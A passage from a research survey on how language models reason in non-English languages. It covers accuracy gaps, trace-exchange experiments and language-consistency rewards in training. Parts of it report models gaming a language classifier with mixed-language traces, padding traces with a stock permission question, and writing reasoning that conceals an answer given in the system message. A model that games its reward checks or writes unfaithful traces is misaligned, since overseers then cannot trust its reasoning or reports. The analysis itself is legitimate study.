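Gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a language effect, because the steering method also affects accuracy. The 14B model solved 82.6% of Chinese problems without a prefix, 88.4% with an English prefix and 89.8% with a Chinese one. The 8B model solved 42.0% of Japanese problems when the researchers blocked non-Japanese tokens and 32.6% when they used a Japanese prefix. Both are still far below its score with English traces.

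Long reasoning also seems to help less in some languages. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-30B-A3B works through the problem briefly in its answer. On Telugu problems, switching the mode on raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.0% when the model worked in English, but only from 68.3% to 68.4% when it worked in Telugu. On Spanish problems, the gain was 10.8 points in English and 2.6 in Spanish. Korean traces had a larger gain than Telugu or Spanish ones, at 5.8 points.

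On the MMMLU knowledge test, the average gap was much smaller than on mathematics for Swahili, at 13.6 points, but slightly larger for Chinese, at 2.9. The loss from reasoning in Swahili also varied between the two tests for individual models. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 42.8 points on mathematics but nothing on MMMLU, where it scored 61.1% with English traces and 62.2% with Swahili ones. QwQ-32B showed the opposite pattern, losing only 12.2 points on mathematics but 36.0 on MMMLU.

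Reasoning in English is not always better. When Zhao and colleagues prefilled traces on MMMLU instead of only giving an instruction, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B over 15 languages rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71. In Bengali, its compliance rate rose from 0.01 to 0.91 and its accuracy from 0.51 to 0.62. Small models did much worse. The distilled 7B model's accuracy in Yoruba fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so the 7B model probably often failed to produce a usable answer.

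The drop in accuracy is clearer on harder questions. Recent models already scored above 90% on MGSM in several languages, so Qi and colleagues built a benchmark called XReasoning. It combines the 250 MGSM problems with questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It has 370 questions, each in 11 languages. The table shows average accuracy when the researchers only told the models which language to reason in, and when they also prefilled the trace in that language. Skywork-OR1 is another family of open-weight reasoning models.

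| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

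These figures probably understate how much accuracy a model loses when its trace language changes. Almost half of the distilled 32B model's AIME traces were already in the requested language before prefilling. If prefilling did not harm those, the average loss of 8.5 points implies a loss of about 16 points for the traces that did change. On AIME, the distilled 7B and 32B models lost nearly the same number of percentage points, but this was about half of the 7B model's accuracy and a third of the 32B model's. The loss therefore shrinks as models get larger, as Qi and colleagues say, but only in relative terms.

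Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, found a similar pattern with distilled models on AIME questions in nine languages. Reasoning in the language of the question instead of English reduced the 32B model's accuracy by 28.8% on average. In all nine languages, the 32B model reasoning this way did no better than the 7B model working entirely in English. Larger models were much better at answering non-English questions when they reasoned in English, but accuracy with Marathi, Telugu and Swahili traces stayed near zero at every size.

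Newer results suggest that the strongest models lose less accuracy when they reason in a language other than English. *DeepSEA* (2026), which evaluates models in Southeast Asian languages, found that reasoning in English was at least as accurate as reasoning in the local language on MGSM and on IndoMMLU, a set of Indonesian exam questions. The gap was wider in lower-resource languages, but frontier models depended less on English than open-weight models did. The English condition also used an English prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trace language. Training can also narrow the gap, but in *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), models rewarded for English traces still generally did better than models rewarded for traces in the prompt language.

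### Exchanging traces between languages

A lower score with Telugu traces could mean that the traces are worse, or that the model makes worse use of them. To investigate this, Zhao and colleagues exchanged traces between languages. The procedure was as follows:

1. The model works through the same MGSM problems in each of 11 languages, and the researchers save its traces.
2. They take a problem in one language, such as Chinese, and replace its trace with the one the model wrote for the same problem in another language, such as Telugu.
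3. The model writes only the final answer, based on the Chinese prompt and the Telugu trace.
4. The researchers compare its accuracy with and without the exchange.

They did this first with traces produced with only an instruction, many of which were in English regardless of the prompt language. They then used prefilled traces, which were mostly in the intended language. Finally, they translated the prefilled traces into English with Google Translate and swapped the translations.

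These are results for the distilled 14B model with prefilled traces. The two approximate values are not stated directly, but they follow from other figures in the paper for the same set-up:

| | Chinese trace | Telugu trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompt | about 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Telugu prompt | 0.87 | about 0.28 |

The language of the trace matters far more than the language of the prompt here. With a Chinese trace, the model does equally well whether the question is in Chinese or Telugu. With a Telugu trace, it does badly in both cases, but scores about 12 points higher when the question is in Chinese. Swahili traces show the same effect, with an accuracy of 0.26 for Swahili prompts and 0.33 for English ones, a difference of about 17 problems out of 250.

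The same trace can lead to different answers when the prompt language changes, because the model writes its answer from both the prompt and the trace. If the trace ends in a clear result, the model can copy it, and the prompt language hardly matters. If the trace is muddled or breaks off, the model has to rely on the question, and it reads English and Chinese better than Swahili and Telugu. MGSM problems are also easy enough that the model can sometimes solve them with little help from the trace. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment shows only that the prompt language matters.

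Translating the Swahili and Telugu traces into English before inserting them usually raised accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model makes better use of the same reasoning when it is in English. That seems likely, but the translation software may also have corrected garbled sentences, so some of the gain could have come from clearer traces.

The exchanges show that Telugu traces are worse than Chinese ones but not why. The model wrote the Chinese trace after seeing the question in Chinese, so inserting that trace after a Telugu prompt supplies both a correct reading of the question and correct reasoning. The gain could come from either. Such exchanges can also test whether a safe trace leads to a safe answer to a harmful request.

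### Misreading, reasoning badly and answering badly

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tried to separate the possible causes of the gap by dividing the work into understanding the question, reasoning about it in English, and writing the answer in the language of the question. In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B writes in its English trace that a Swahili question is confusing, then leaves out a condition about one bad orange and gets the answer wrong.

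To measure misunderstanding, they started the trace with a correct English translation of the question, taken from the benchmark itself. To measure bad answering, they ignored the written answer and took the result from the trace. If accuracy is S₀ without either change, S_U with the translation, S_T with the result taken from the trace, and S_UT with both, the contribution of misunderstanding is

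φ_U = ½ [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

This is the average of what the translation adds by itself and what it adds on top of the other change. The contribution of bad answering, φ_T, has the same formula with U and T swapped. The rest of the gap counts as bad reasoning.

On the easiest PolyMath problems, Qwen3-4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. Its Swahili score rose to 88.0% when it was given a translation of the question, to 31.7% when the result was taken from its reasoning trace, and to 90.1% with both changes. Misunderstanding the question therefore accounts for about 58.6 points, or almost nine-tenths of the gap, while errors in giving the final answer account for 2.3 points and reasoning for the remaining 6.4.

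The pattern also held on harder problems from competitions, where the translation raised the Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the English score of 53.9%. Across ten languages and five models, the better a model translated a language into English, the better it solved problems in that language (r = 0.951).

This is strong evidence about why models do worse on Swahili questions when they reason in English. It can't show what happens when they reason in Swahili, because nearly all the traces in the study were in English.

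Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, made the opposite comparison. They kept the question in English, so that the model should have had no trouble reading it, and prefilled the trace in one of 11 other languages. On medium-difficulty PolyMath problems, Qwen3-4B scored as follows, with Swahili and Telugu averaged:

| Question | Trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 53.6% |
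| Swahili or Telugu | English | 29.2% |
| English | Swahili or Telugu | 2.0% |

On these problems, reasoning in a low-resource language lowers accuracy much more than misreading the question does. The model averaged 44.5% on English questions with traces in high-resource languages, so most of the loss occurs in the languages with the least training text. The loss also depends on difficulty, since the same model solved 62.4% of the easiest problems with Swahili and Telugu traces.

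Trace length may explain why the findings differ. Barua and colleagues note that earlier work with short traces attributed the gap mainly to misunderstanding, while the language of the reasoning mattered more in their own experiments with long traces. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and later steps build on earlier mistakes.

#### What goes wrong in the trace

To find out how the traces fail, Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct solutions. For each problem, an AI model wrote five English solutions, and another turned each solution into a graph. The nodes, or anchors, are facts and results that the solution needs, and the arrows show which ones depend on which. The second model then checked which anchors appeared in each trace, whatever its language. Three scores summarise the comparison:

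- Committed anchor recall is the share of the anchors that the trace correctly establishes.
- Path monotonic fidelity is the share of the arrows for which the trace establishes both anchors in a workable order.
- The harmful action rate is the share of relevant steps that introduce a problem, such as a contradiction, an arithmetic mistake, the use of a wrong quantity or pointless repetition.

One Swahili trace in the paper starts with a total of 1,000 and correctly takes a quarter of it, 250. It should then subtract to get 750 and take a third of that, but it takes a third of the 250 instead. Suppose the graph contained only four anchors: the total, the quarter, the remainder and the third of the remainder. The trace establishes the first two, so its recall is 0.5. The graph would have four arrows: total to quarter, total to remainder, quarter to remainder, and remainder to third. Only the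 first arrow connects two anchors that the trace establishes, so its fidelity is 0.25.

For Qwen3-4B on medium-difficulty problems, the scores were:

| Trace language | Anchor recall | Path fidelity | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| French | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Telugu | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The scores help describe failures, but they don't show the cause by themselves. A trace that gets stuck repeating a sentence will miss most of the anchors, just like one that reasons incorrectly to the end.

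Another experiment suggests that repetition causes much of the low accuracy with Swahili traces. A program checked each trace for repetition a quarter of the way to the length limit and, if it found any, made the model start the problem again. This raised accuracy in Swahili from 4.8% to 35.2%, whereas retrying the same proportion of problems at random raised it only to 11.2%. Qwen3-4B could evidently do more mathematics in Swahili than its initial score suggested, but often failed to keep producing coherent text. In Telugu, checking for repetition raised accuracy only from 8.0% to 8.8%.

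The limit on trace length may also have exaggerated the drop in accuracy for low-resource languages. Models often need more tokens to express the same content in these languages, so a tight limit could cut off Swahili and Telugu traces before English ones. Zhang and colleagues used limits that varied with difficulty, and their low-resource traces averaged only about 7,000 tokens. In their study, the model solved 53.6% of the medium problems in English, while the same model solved 74.7% when Kang and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens.

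Barua and colleagues also found signs of trouble with producing text when they classified the distilled 70B model's wrong answers on AIME. When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of the errors were faulty reasoning steps and 0.7% were failures of text generation, such as endless repetition. When it reasoned in the language of the question, the shares were 34.4% and 11.3%. Misunderstanding the problem accounted for a similar share in both cases. The model made more errors overall when it didn't reason in English, so the lower share of faulty steps does not mean that it made fewer of them.

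#### Getting from the trace to the answer

In the study by Kang and colleagues, errors in turning the trace into a final answer had little effect on accuracy. Taking the result from the trace instead of the final answer never changed average accuracy by more than half a point. Once the model has worked out a number in English, it can nearly always copy it into a Swahili answer. But the tasks were mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, and explaining something in good Swahili would be a harder test.

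Scoring only the final result also hides failures to answer in the requested language. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, OLMo-3-7B-Think was asked to answer Chinese problems in Chinese, but the share of its answers in Chinese fell from 77.6% on the easiest problems to 13.9% at the next difficulty level. A correct number in an English explanation counts as correct, even if the person who asked can't read English.

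#### What good traces have in common

So far, the standard for good reasoning has been a correct solution in English. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) tested whether the same qualities are associated with correct answers in other languages. They took traces from four models in ten languages, all written in the language of the question, and measured 16 features, including the number of steps, the share of steps that check earlier work, and similarity to an English trace for the same problem. For each feature, they estimated how much the chance of a correct answer changes when the feature rises from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

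Most features of the reasoning correlated with accuracy in the same direction in every language. Steps that did calculations or contributed directly to the answer were associated with correct answers, and expressions of confusion with wrong ones. On school mathematics problems, however, more self-checking was associated with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. Perhaps models check more in those two languages because they are already confused, or perhaps the checks introduce new mistakes. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

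Ki and colleagues then generated 32 traces for each question and used one feature at a time to pick the best. On AIME, picking the trace with the most steps that contributed directly to the answer raised accuracy by up to 10%. Picking the trace most similar to an English one did not improve accuracy significantly. They argue that developers should be wary of rewarding models for imitating English reasoning. This is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only modestly, because they chose the features and tested them on the same 60 AIME questions.

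### The case against always reasoning in English

On accuracy alone, most of these results favour English traces. One objection is that a model reasoning in English has to translate the question first and can lose part of its meaning. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, call this getting "Lost in Translation". They had GPT-4o-mini identify which of QwQ-32B's wrong answers were caused by a translation mistake in the English trace. On MGSM, the share was 77% in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On a harder set of GPQA questions, it ranged from 44% to 33%.

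These are shares of wrong answers, so they can be large even when translation mistakes are rare. If a model gets 90% of questions right in English and mistranslation causes 77% of its errors, then mistranslation led to wrong answers on fewer than 8% of all questions. Reasoning in the original language would improve accuracy only if it avoided more errors than it added. Saji and colleagues found that English traces were generally more accurate, with the largest advantage in low-resource languages, where translation mistakes were also most common.

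Reasoning in the original language also probably would not avoid all of these errors. A model that mistranslates a condition in a Swahili problem may not have understood it, and would then probably get it wrong in Swahili too. GPT-4o-mini's judgment that an error came from translation does not establish that the model would have answered correctly with a Swahili trace. A direct test would count the questions that the same model gets right when reasoning in Swahili and wrong when reasoning in English.

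Better translation might be a simpler remedy. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to tell from the model's internal state when it had misunderstood a question, and had GPT-4.1 translate only those questions. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the easiest PolyMath problems rose from 81.1% to 88.0%, and its accuracy in Swahili rose from 29.3% to 81.3%. About 19% of questions were translated, and translating all of them gave an average of 89.4%. Users who can't read English would still have no trace they can check.

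Translation can do more damage when exact wording matters. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested models on answering German questions from German documents. In one example, the English trace drops the umlaut from the river name "Südask", while the German trace keeps it. The paper found that matching the trace language to the question and documents helped, but forcing the model to reason in German did not beat letting it reason in English as usual.

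In tests by Tam and colleagues, reasoning in the local language improved answers to cultural questions for only some regions, though they conclude that it benefits cultural tasks. They used CulturalBench-Hard, a set of questions about customs and daily life in 30 countries and regions. They kept the questions in English and prefilled the trace in either English or the main language of the country concerned. They report average gains from using the local language of 1.0 point in southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania.

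The gain in Oceania can't be an effect of language. The Oceanian countries in the list of prefixes are Australia and New Zealand, and the "local" prefix for both was "Okay", the same as the English one. The 2.9-point difference must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs, so the smaller gain in southern Europe is unconvincing too. The questions were in English, so the experiment could not test whether a local-language trace helps with a question asked in that language.

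Two later studies give little support to the idea that reasoning in the local language improves performance. *MET* (2026), which covers moral reasoning across cultures, kept both prompts and answers in the local language. Forcing Qwen3-4B to reason in that language as well lowered its performance by 2.17 points on average. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* trained an 8B model to reason in Japanese. At best, the model matched strong English-reasoning models on several mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, and it did worse than the baseline models on tests of Japanese culture. The model may contain knowledge about Japan that it can't use when reasoning in Japanese, or the training may have weakened that knowledge. To find out which, researchers would need to test the trained model on the same cultural questions with English traces.

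## Training models to reason in a chosen language

Most of the models in the previous section had learned to reason in English before researchers forced them to use other languages at run time. The accuracy gap that remains after training with a language consistency reward is a better measure of how much reasoning in another language hurts performance.

### How a language consistency reward works

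Training with this reward usually uses GRPO, which samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One program checks each answer, another identifies the language of each trace, and a formula combines the two results into one reward. The reward provides no examples of good reasoning in Swahili, for example, so training can only reinforce Swahili traces that the model already writes some of the time.

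Training methods differ in how they combine the rewards for language and correctness. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the language reward is the share of the trace's words that are in the target language, and DeepSeek adds it directly to the other rewards. *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LANG, a method that gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the trace and answer are both in the language of the question, the format is right and the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

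Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem in Swahili. The scores here are invented, and they leave out the reward for format:

| Trace | Answer | Words in Swahili | Proportional reward | Compared with average | All-or-nothing reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 100% | 2.0 | +0.95 | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | Correct | 20% | 1.2 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | Wrong | 100% | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |
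| D | Wrong | 0% | 0.0 | −1.05 | 0 | −0.25 |

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, but that doesn't change which traces gain. Trace B, which is correct but mostly in English, gains under the proportional reward and loses under the all-or-nothing one.

Under the proportional reward, whether B is rewarded or penalized depends on the rest of the group. If D had also been correct and entirely in Swahili, the average would have risen from 1.05 to 1.55, and B would have been penalized for scoring below it. The group's average is the share of correct answers plus the average share of Swahili words. A correct trace entirely in English scores 1, so it is rewarded only when the group's average is below 1. A model that solves 30% of problems and writes 40% of its words in Swahili is still rewarded for a correct English trace. Once it solves 60% and writes 70% in Swahili, it is penalized for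 the same trace.

Each design has a weakness when the model is bad at reasoning in the target language. If trace A had been wrong, the proportional reward would favour A and C because they are in Swahili, even though both are wrong. The all-or-nothing reward would give all four traces a score of 0, so none would beat the average and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

Fan and colleagues address this shortage of successful traces with hints. Early in training, the prompt includes a worked solution in the question's language, written by another model. The hint gets shorter as training goes on and disappears sooner for languages in which the model already succeeds often. In a pilot study, hints of fixed length raised the reward during training but lowered accuracy on tests without hints, where the model also repeated itself more.

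In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) train their M-Thinker models with a harsher penalty. Any language mismatch in the trace or answer scores −1, while a wrong answer in the right language scores 0. In the example, trace B would therefore rank below trace C, even though B is correct. Correct answers in the right language score between 1 and 2, depending on how well DeepSeek-V3 judges the trace's intermediate results to match those in the model's own English solution to the same problem. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) similarly combines a language reward of 1 or 0 with rewards for matching the steps of a reference solution.

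### DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral

DeepSeek introduced its language reward after R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces. In an experiment, models trained with and without the reward performed similarly in mathematics, but the one trained with it did slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted this drop in performance because people prefer traces they can read.

*Magistral* (2025) describes the first reasoning models from the French company Mistral, which wanted them to reason in the user's language. In early experiments without a language constraint, the outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and added a reward of 0.1 when a classifier found that the problem, trace and answer were all in the same language. A correct answer in the right format received 1.0,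 so in most groups of sampled responses, a correct trace in the wrong language would still have scored above the average.

The bonus was apparently enough. *Magistral* reports that the model followed the user's language with very little switching, and that it could also reason in languages outside the training set, although it gives no figures for either claim. On the 2024 AIME problems, Magistral Medium scored as follows:

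| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6% |
| Spanish | 69.3% |
| French | 68.5% |
| German | 66.8% |
| Italian | 66.7% |
| Russian | 65.0% |
| Chinese | 63.7% |

The prompt language changed along with the trace language, so the gaps of 4.3 to 9.9 points may not come only from reasoning in another language. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may have caused them, but also says that the model had roughly similar gaps before the reasoning training. To separate the two effects, Mistral would have had to let the model reason in English about the translated problems.

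### Larger gains in language control

The M-Thinker models started out much worse at staying in the question's language. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept both its trace and its answer in that language only 21% of the time, averaged over ten languages, and less than 1% of the time for Japanese, Korean and Thai. An instruction in the prompt raised the average to 31%, and training raised it to nearly 100%. The reward wasn't responsible for the whole gain, because before reinforcement learning, Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained the models on about 20,000 correct solutions in five languages, written by a much larger version of R1.

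Fan and colleagues compared several methods on MMATH, a set of competition and other mathematics problems in ten languages. They counted an answer only if it was correct and the whole response was in the language of the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.0% before training, although it solved 23.8% of the problems if language didn't matter. These are its scores after training:

| Training | Correct and in the right language |
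|---|---|
| Reward for correctness and format only | 3.3% |
| The same, with a language reward | 26.3% |
| M-Thinker's method | 24.4% |
| LANG | 28.6% |

Without a language reward, the model scored 30.9% on English problems and less than 1% in each of the other nine languages, presumably because it drifted into English. A simple language reward fixed most of this problem, and LANG's hints added only 2.3 points.

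### Gaming the language check

A model rewarded for reasoning in a chosen language can learn to pass the language check without reasoning entirely in that language. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained M-Thinker from a different starting model and found that its Thai traces often contained English and Chinese words. The traces still passed because the classifier assigns a language to the whole response, and they contained enough Thai. The researchers suspect that the model used English and Chinese, its stronger languages, to earn the reward for matching its English solution, and added enough Thai to avoid the penalty.

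Stricter measurement supports this. The researchers counted an answer as successful if it was correct and at least 80% of the steps in its trace were in the target language. M-Thinker scored 38.2% on MMATH, slightly above the 37.9% for their own method. When they raised the requirement to 95% of steps, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and their method only to 34.3%. The researchers, who were developing a competing method, tested their own reproduction of M-Thinker, so the original models may not have the same problem. Still, "nearly 100%" consistency on a whole-response check does not guarantee that a person who reads only Thai could follow the traces.

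The paper's own method, PCS, checks the language of each step and ignores steps that are only mathematics. A correct answer earns a bonus of 0.1 if enough of the remaining steps are in the target language. The required share starts at 10% and rises by 10 percentage points, up to a limit of 95%, whenever at least 90% of the correct answers meet it. The model therefore reasons in a mix of languages before it learns to reason in one language.

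The researchers also tested a version whose bonus grew in proportion to the share of target-language steps, as in R1's reward. The traces switched to the target language faster, but accuracy was lower throughout training. The researchers think the model switched before it had learned to reason well in the new language. This is some evidence against proportional rewards, but it comes from small models. This version also gave the bonus only for correct answers, unlike R1's reward.

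The PCS results also give a rough estimate of how much language control reduces accuracy. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, training on correctness alone gave an average accuracy of 40.0% on MMATH problems in five languages, with over 90% of the reasoning steps in a language other than the question's. Adding a reward for the language of the whole response reduced accuracy to 31.8%, while PCS reached 38.3%. With the 4B model, PCS was as accurate as training on correctness alone. The models had different preparatory training, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the accuracy lost with the whole-response reward seems to come from the training method rather than from language control itself.

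### The English advantage after training

The broadest comparison is *GRPO Beyond English*, which researchers at Apple published in August 2026. They trained separate copies of nine models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on puzzles in each of 11 languages. Some copies received a bonus for reasoning in English, and others for reasoning in the language of the prompt. The bonus was half the reward for a correct answer and was given only when the answer was correct.

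On the languages used in training, models rewarded for English reasoning did better by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. This gap is much smaller than those in the earlier run-time experiments. For example, the distilled 32B model lost 8.5 points on AIME when Qi and colleagues prefilled traces in 11 languages. The advantage of English was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

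These results show that training helps, but they probably understate the remaining loss in performance. The researchers trained a model to reason in a language only if it already did so in at least 2.5% of its initial traces, and they compared only the cases in which both rewards succeeded in controlling the language. This excludes many of the cases in which a model is worst at the language. Some gaps are also much larger than the averages. For the smallest Gemma model, English reasoning was better by more than ten points on easy mathematics after training in Spanish, Thai or Swahili.

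The other reason is that the comparison is between two newly trained models, so the gap between them can be small even when both are much worse than the original. On the harder PolyMath problems, Qwen3-8B lost 14.1 points on average even when it was trained with the English reward, measured in the language of the training prompts. Training on English prompts mostly avoided this loss. The study also ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between individual languages may be due to chance.

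#### Prompts in languages outside the training set

Suppose a model has learned to reason in Japanese about Japanese prompts, and a user then asks it something in Korean. It could reason in Japanese, Korean or English. *GRPO Beyond English* measured how often each kind of choice occurs:

| Reward and training prompts | Trace language for prompts in an untrained language |
|---|---|
| Prompt language, one training language | 51.0% training language, 35.0% prompt language, 9.0% English |
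| Prompt language, 11 training languages | Consistently the prompt language |
| English, one training language | 89.7% English |
| English, 11 training languages | 99.1% English |

Models trained in one language, such as Japanese, apparently learn a mixture of "reason in Japanese" and "reason in the user's language", because both rules earn the same reward during training. Training on several languages distinguishes the rules, because only the second earns the reward on every prompt. This fits Mistral's report that Magistral, which was trained on seven languages including English, could also reason in others. When training uses only one language, a reward meant to make traces readable to users can produce traces in a language that is neither the user's nor English.

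### The Japanese case study

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* describes using a language reward to train an 8B model to reason only in Japanese. This failed with the ordinary Qwen-3-8B. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese, all on tasks that asked for Japanese. A version of the same model with extensive further training on Japanese text learned to reason in Japanese in only a few hundred steps. The reward could only reinforce Japanese reasoning that the model already produced, and the ordinary model produced almost none.

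The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, wrote Japanese in 100% of its traces, even when the prompt was in English. The test was lenient, because a trace needed only one character of hiragana, a Japanese script, to pass. However, the published examples are entirely in Japanese.

CAT-Thinking was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks but fell behind on the Japanese versions of a science test and a mathematics test. The author suspects this is because most of the training tasks were in English. All the models could write at most 4,096 tokens per response, which probably hurt Qwen-3 more, since it tends to write long traces. The gap might have been wider with a higher limit.

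CAT-Thinking also did worse on moral and cultural questions than the Japanese model it came from:

| Test | Before reasoning training in Japanese | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgments from Japan | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Moral judgments from English speakers, translated into Japanese | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Jubaku, a Japanese cultural test | 97.9% | 85.8% |

Performance fell on the translated moral questions as well as the Japanese ones, so the author attributes the drop to a general loss of social judgment from training mainly on mathematics, coding and logic. The effect of the trace language remains unknown because the starting model reasoned mostly in English on English tasks and in a mixture of languages on Japanese ones, and the study did not train an English-reasoning model on the same tasks.

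Japanese traces can be much shorter than English ones. On one biology question that both models answered correctly, CAT-Thinking wrote 1,646 characters in Japanese and Qwen-3 wrote 11,963 in English. This is one example, and Japanese usually needs fewer characters than English to express the same thing, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning in Japanese is seven times as efficient. The author penalised responses that exceeded the length limit during training, and suspects that this made the model more concise.

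In CAT-Thinking, 84.8% of traces open with the question of whether the model is allowed to solve this type of problem. In the published examples, the answer that follows is typically yes, because the problem does not fall into a prohibited category. A reader could easily mistake this for a safety check, but the question appears in all of the model's AIME traces, where there is nothing to prohibit. The author attributes the pattern to training, which gave no reward to traces shorter than ten tokens, so the model learned to use a stock sentence that was long enough.

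### Sampling traces in several languages

Another approach trains the model to reason in several languages instead of one. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each training problem five times, once in any language and four times in languages picked at random from a list of ten. The reward depended on correctness and format, not language. For example, if the Chinese attempt succeeded and the English one failed, training reinforced the Chinese attempt, and what the model learned could carry over to other languages.

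The main comparison is with ordinary GRPO on the same multilingual problems, where the model wrote every response in English. These are averages over three mathematics tests and one test of common sense:

| Model and training | English questions | Questions in all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 63.9% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with English responses | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| GRPO with several languages | 70.6% | 56.6% |
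| Llama3-8B-Instruct, before | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| GRPO with English responses | 46.9% | 36.8% |
| GRPO with several languages | 48.6% | 38.5% |

Sampling in several languages helped both models. On English questions, it beat English-only sampling by 3.8 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. Wu and colleagues argue that each language leads the model to try different ways of solving a problem. Qwen gained the most in common sense, at 6.5 points, even though all the training problems were mathematical.

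The results don't establish that language caused the gains. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so any method that makes the attempts more varied might help. Five differently worded English instructions would have been a useful comparison. The models also weren't trained to write long traces, where reasoning outside English has hurt performance the most.

### The dispute over readable traces

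Developers disagree about whether to require reasoning traces to be in a readable language. Those in favor argue that users and overseers can then inspect the reasoning. A user can check, for example, whether the model misread the question or made a bad assumption. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* concludes that a model that reasons in English is currently more capable, but that Japanese traces are still worth having, partly because Japanese speakers can read and audit them directly.

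One argument against requiring a model to reason in a chosen language is that the constraint reduces its capability. A reward for correct answers does not require a model to stay in one human language, so if mixed or unusual text works better, forbidding it must make the model worse. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a model would perform better if it could think in any language, including code, with a translation for the user afterwards. It also acknowledges that users gain confidence from inspecting the trace. Translation would preserve some of that benefit, but the reader would then depend on the translation to include every important detail.

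The evidence for a large loss of capability is weaker than it first appears, because most of it concerns the effect of reasoning in a language *other than English*. The difference of 1.3 to 4.1 points in *GRPO Beyond English* is between two readable languages. Wu and colleagues show that freedom to explore several languages can help, but a model can do this while writing each trace in only one. DeepSeek's experiment comes closest to testing readability itself, and it found only a slight loss in coding. Li and colleagues found a larger effect when they prevented a model from using any English in its Chinese traces, but they blocked English tokens at run time and did not train the model to reason without them.

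Users and overseers may therefore want traces in different languages. Rewarding English produces traces that an English-reading overseer can follow, probably with little loss of accuracy, but a user who reads only Swahili needs traces in Swahili, where accuracy falls most.

The other objection is that rewarding readable text teaches the model to write for the reward, which depends on how the trace looks and not on whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. M-Thinker's mixed Thai and CAT-Thinking's requests for permission both show models learning to write text because it satisfies a rule. Neither example shows that the rest of the trace is misleading, and unconstrained traces can also contain useless text.

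A more worrying observation comes from the Japanese case study, where the author created training data for a second model by giving the model under development the correct answer in a system message. The message also told the model to think the matter through and use its own judgment. The model wrote Japanese traces that appeared to work towards the answer and did not mention having received it. The author knew that these traces were unfaithful but used 5,000 such examples for training because they led to the right actions. This failure of disclosure is not evidence that Japanese traces disclose less than English ones, since there was no English comparison and the instructions in the system message may have encouraged the omission.

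The study also used the logit lens to see which languages the models' layers favoured at the start of a trace. On English science questions, CAT-Thinking's preference for non-English tokens was almost the same as its starting model's when averaged over all layers (a difference of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1), but much higher in the last six (0.435). The author concludes that the change is more than superficial. An equally natural reading is that training mainly changed the language of the output and left much of the earlier processing alone. A fully Japanese trace is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal processing is in Japanese too, though the trace could still be faithful, since a translation can be accurate.

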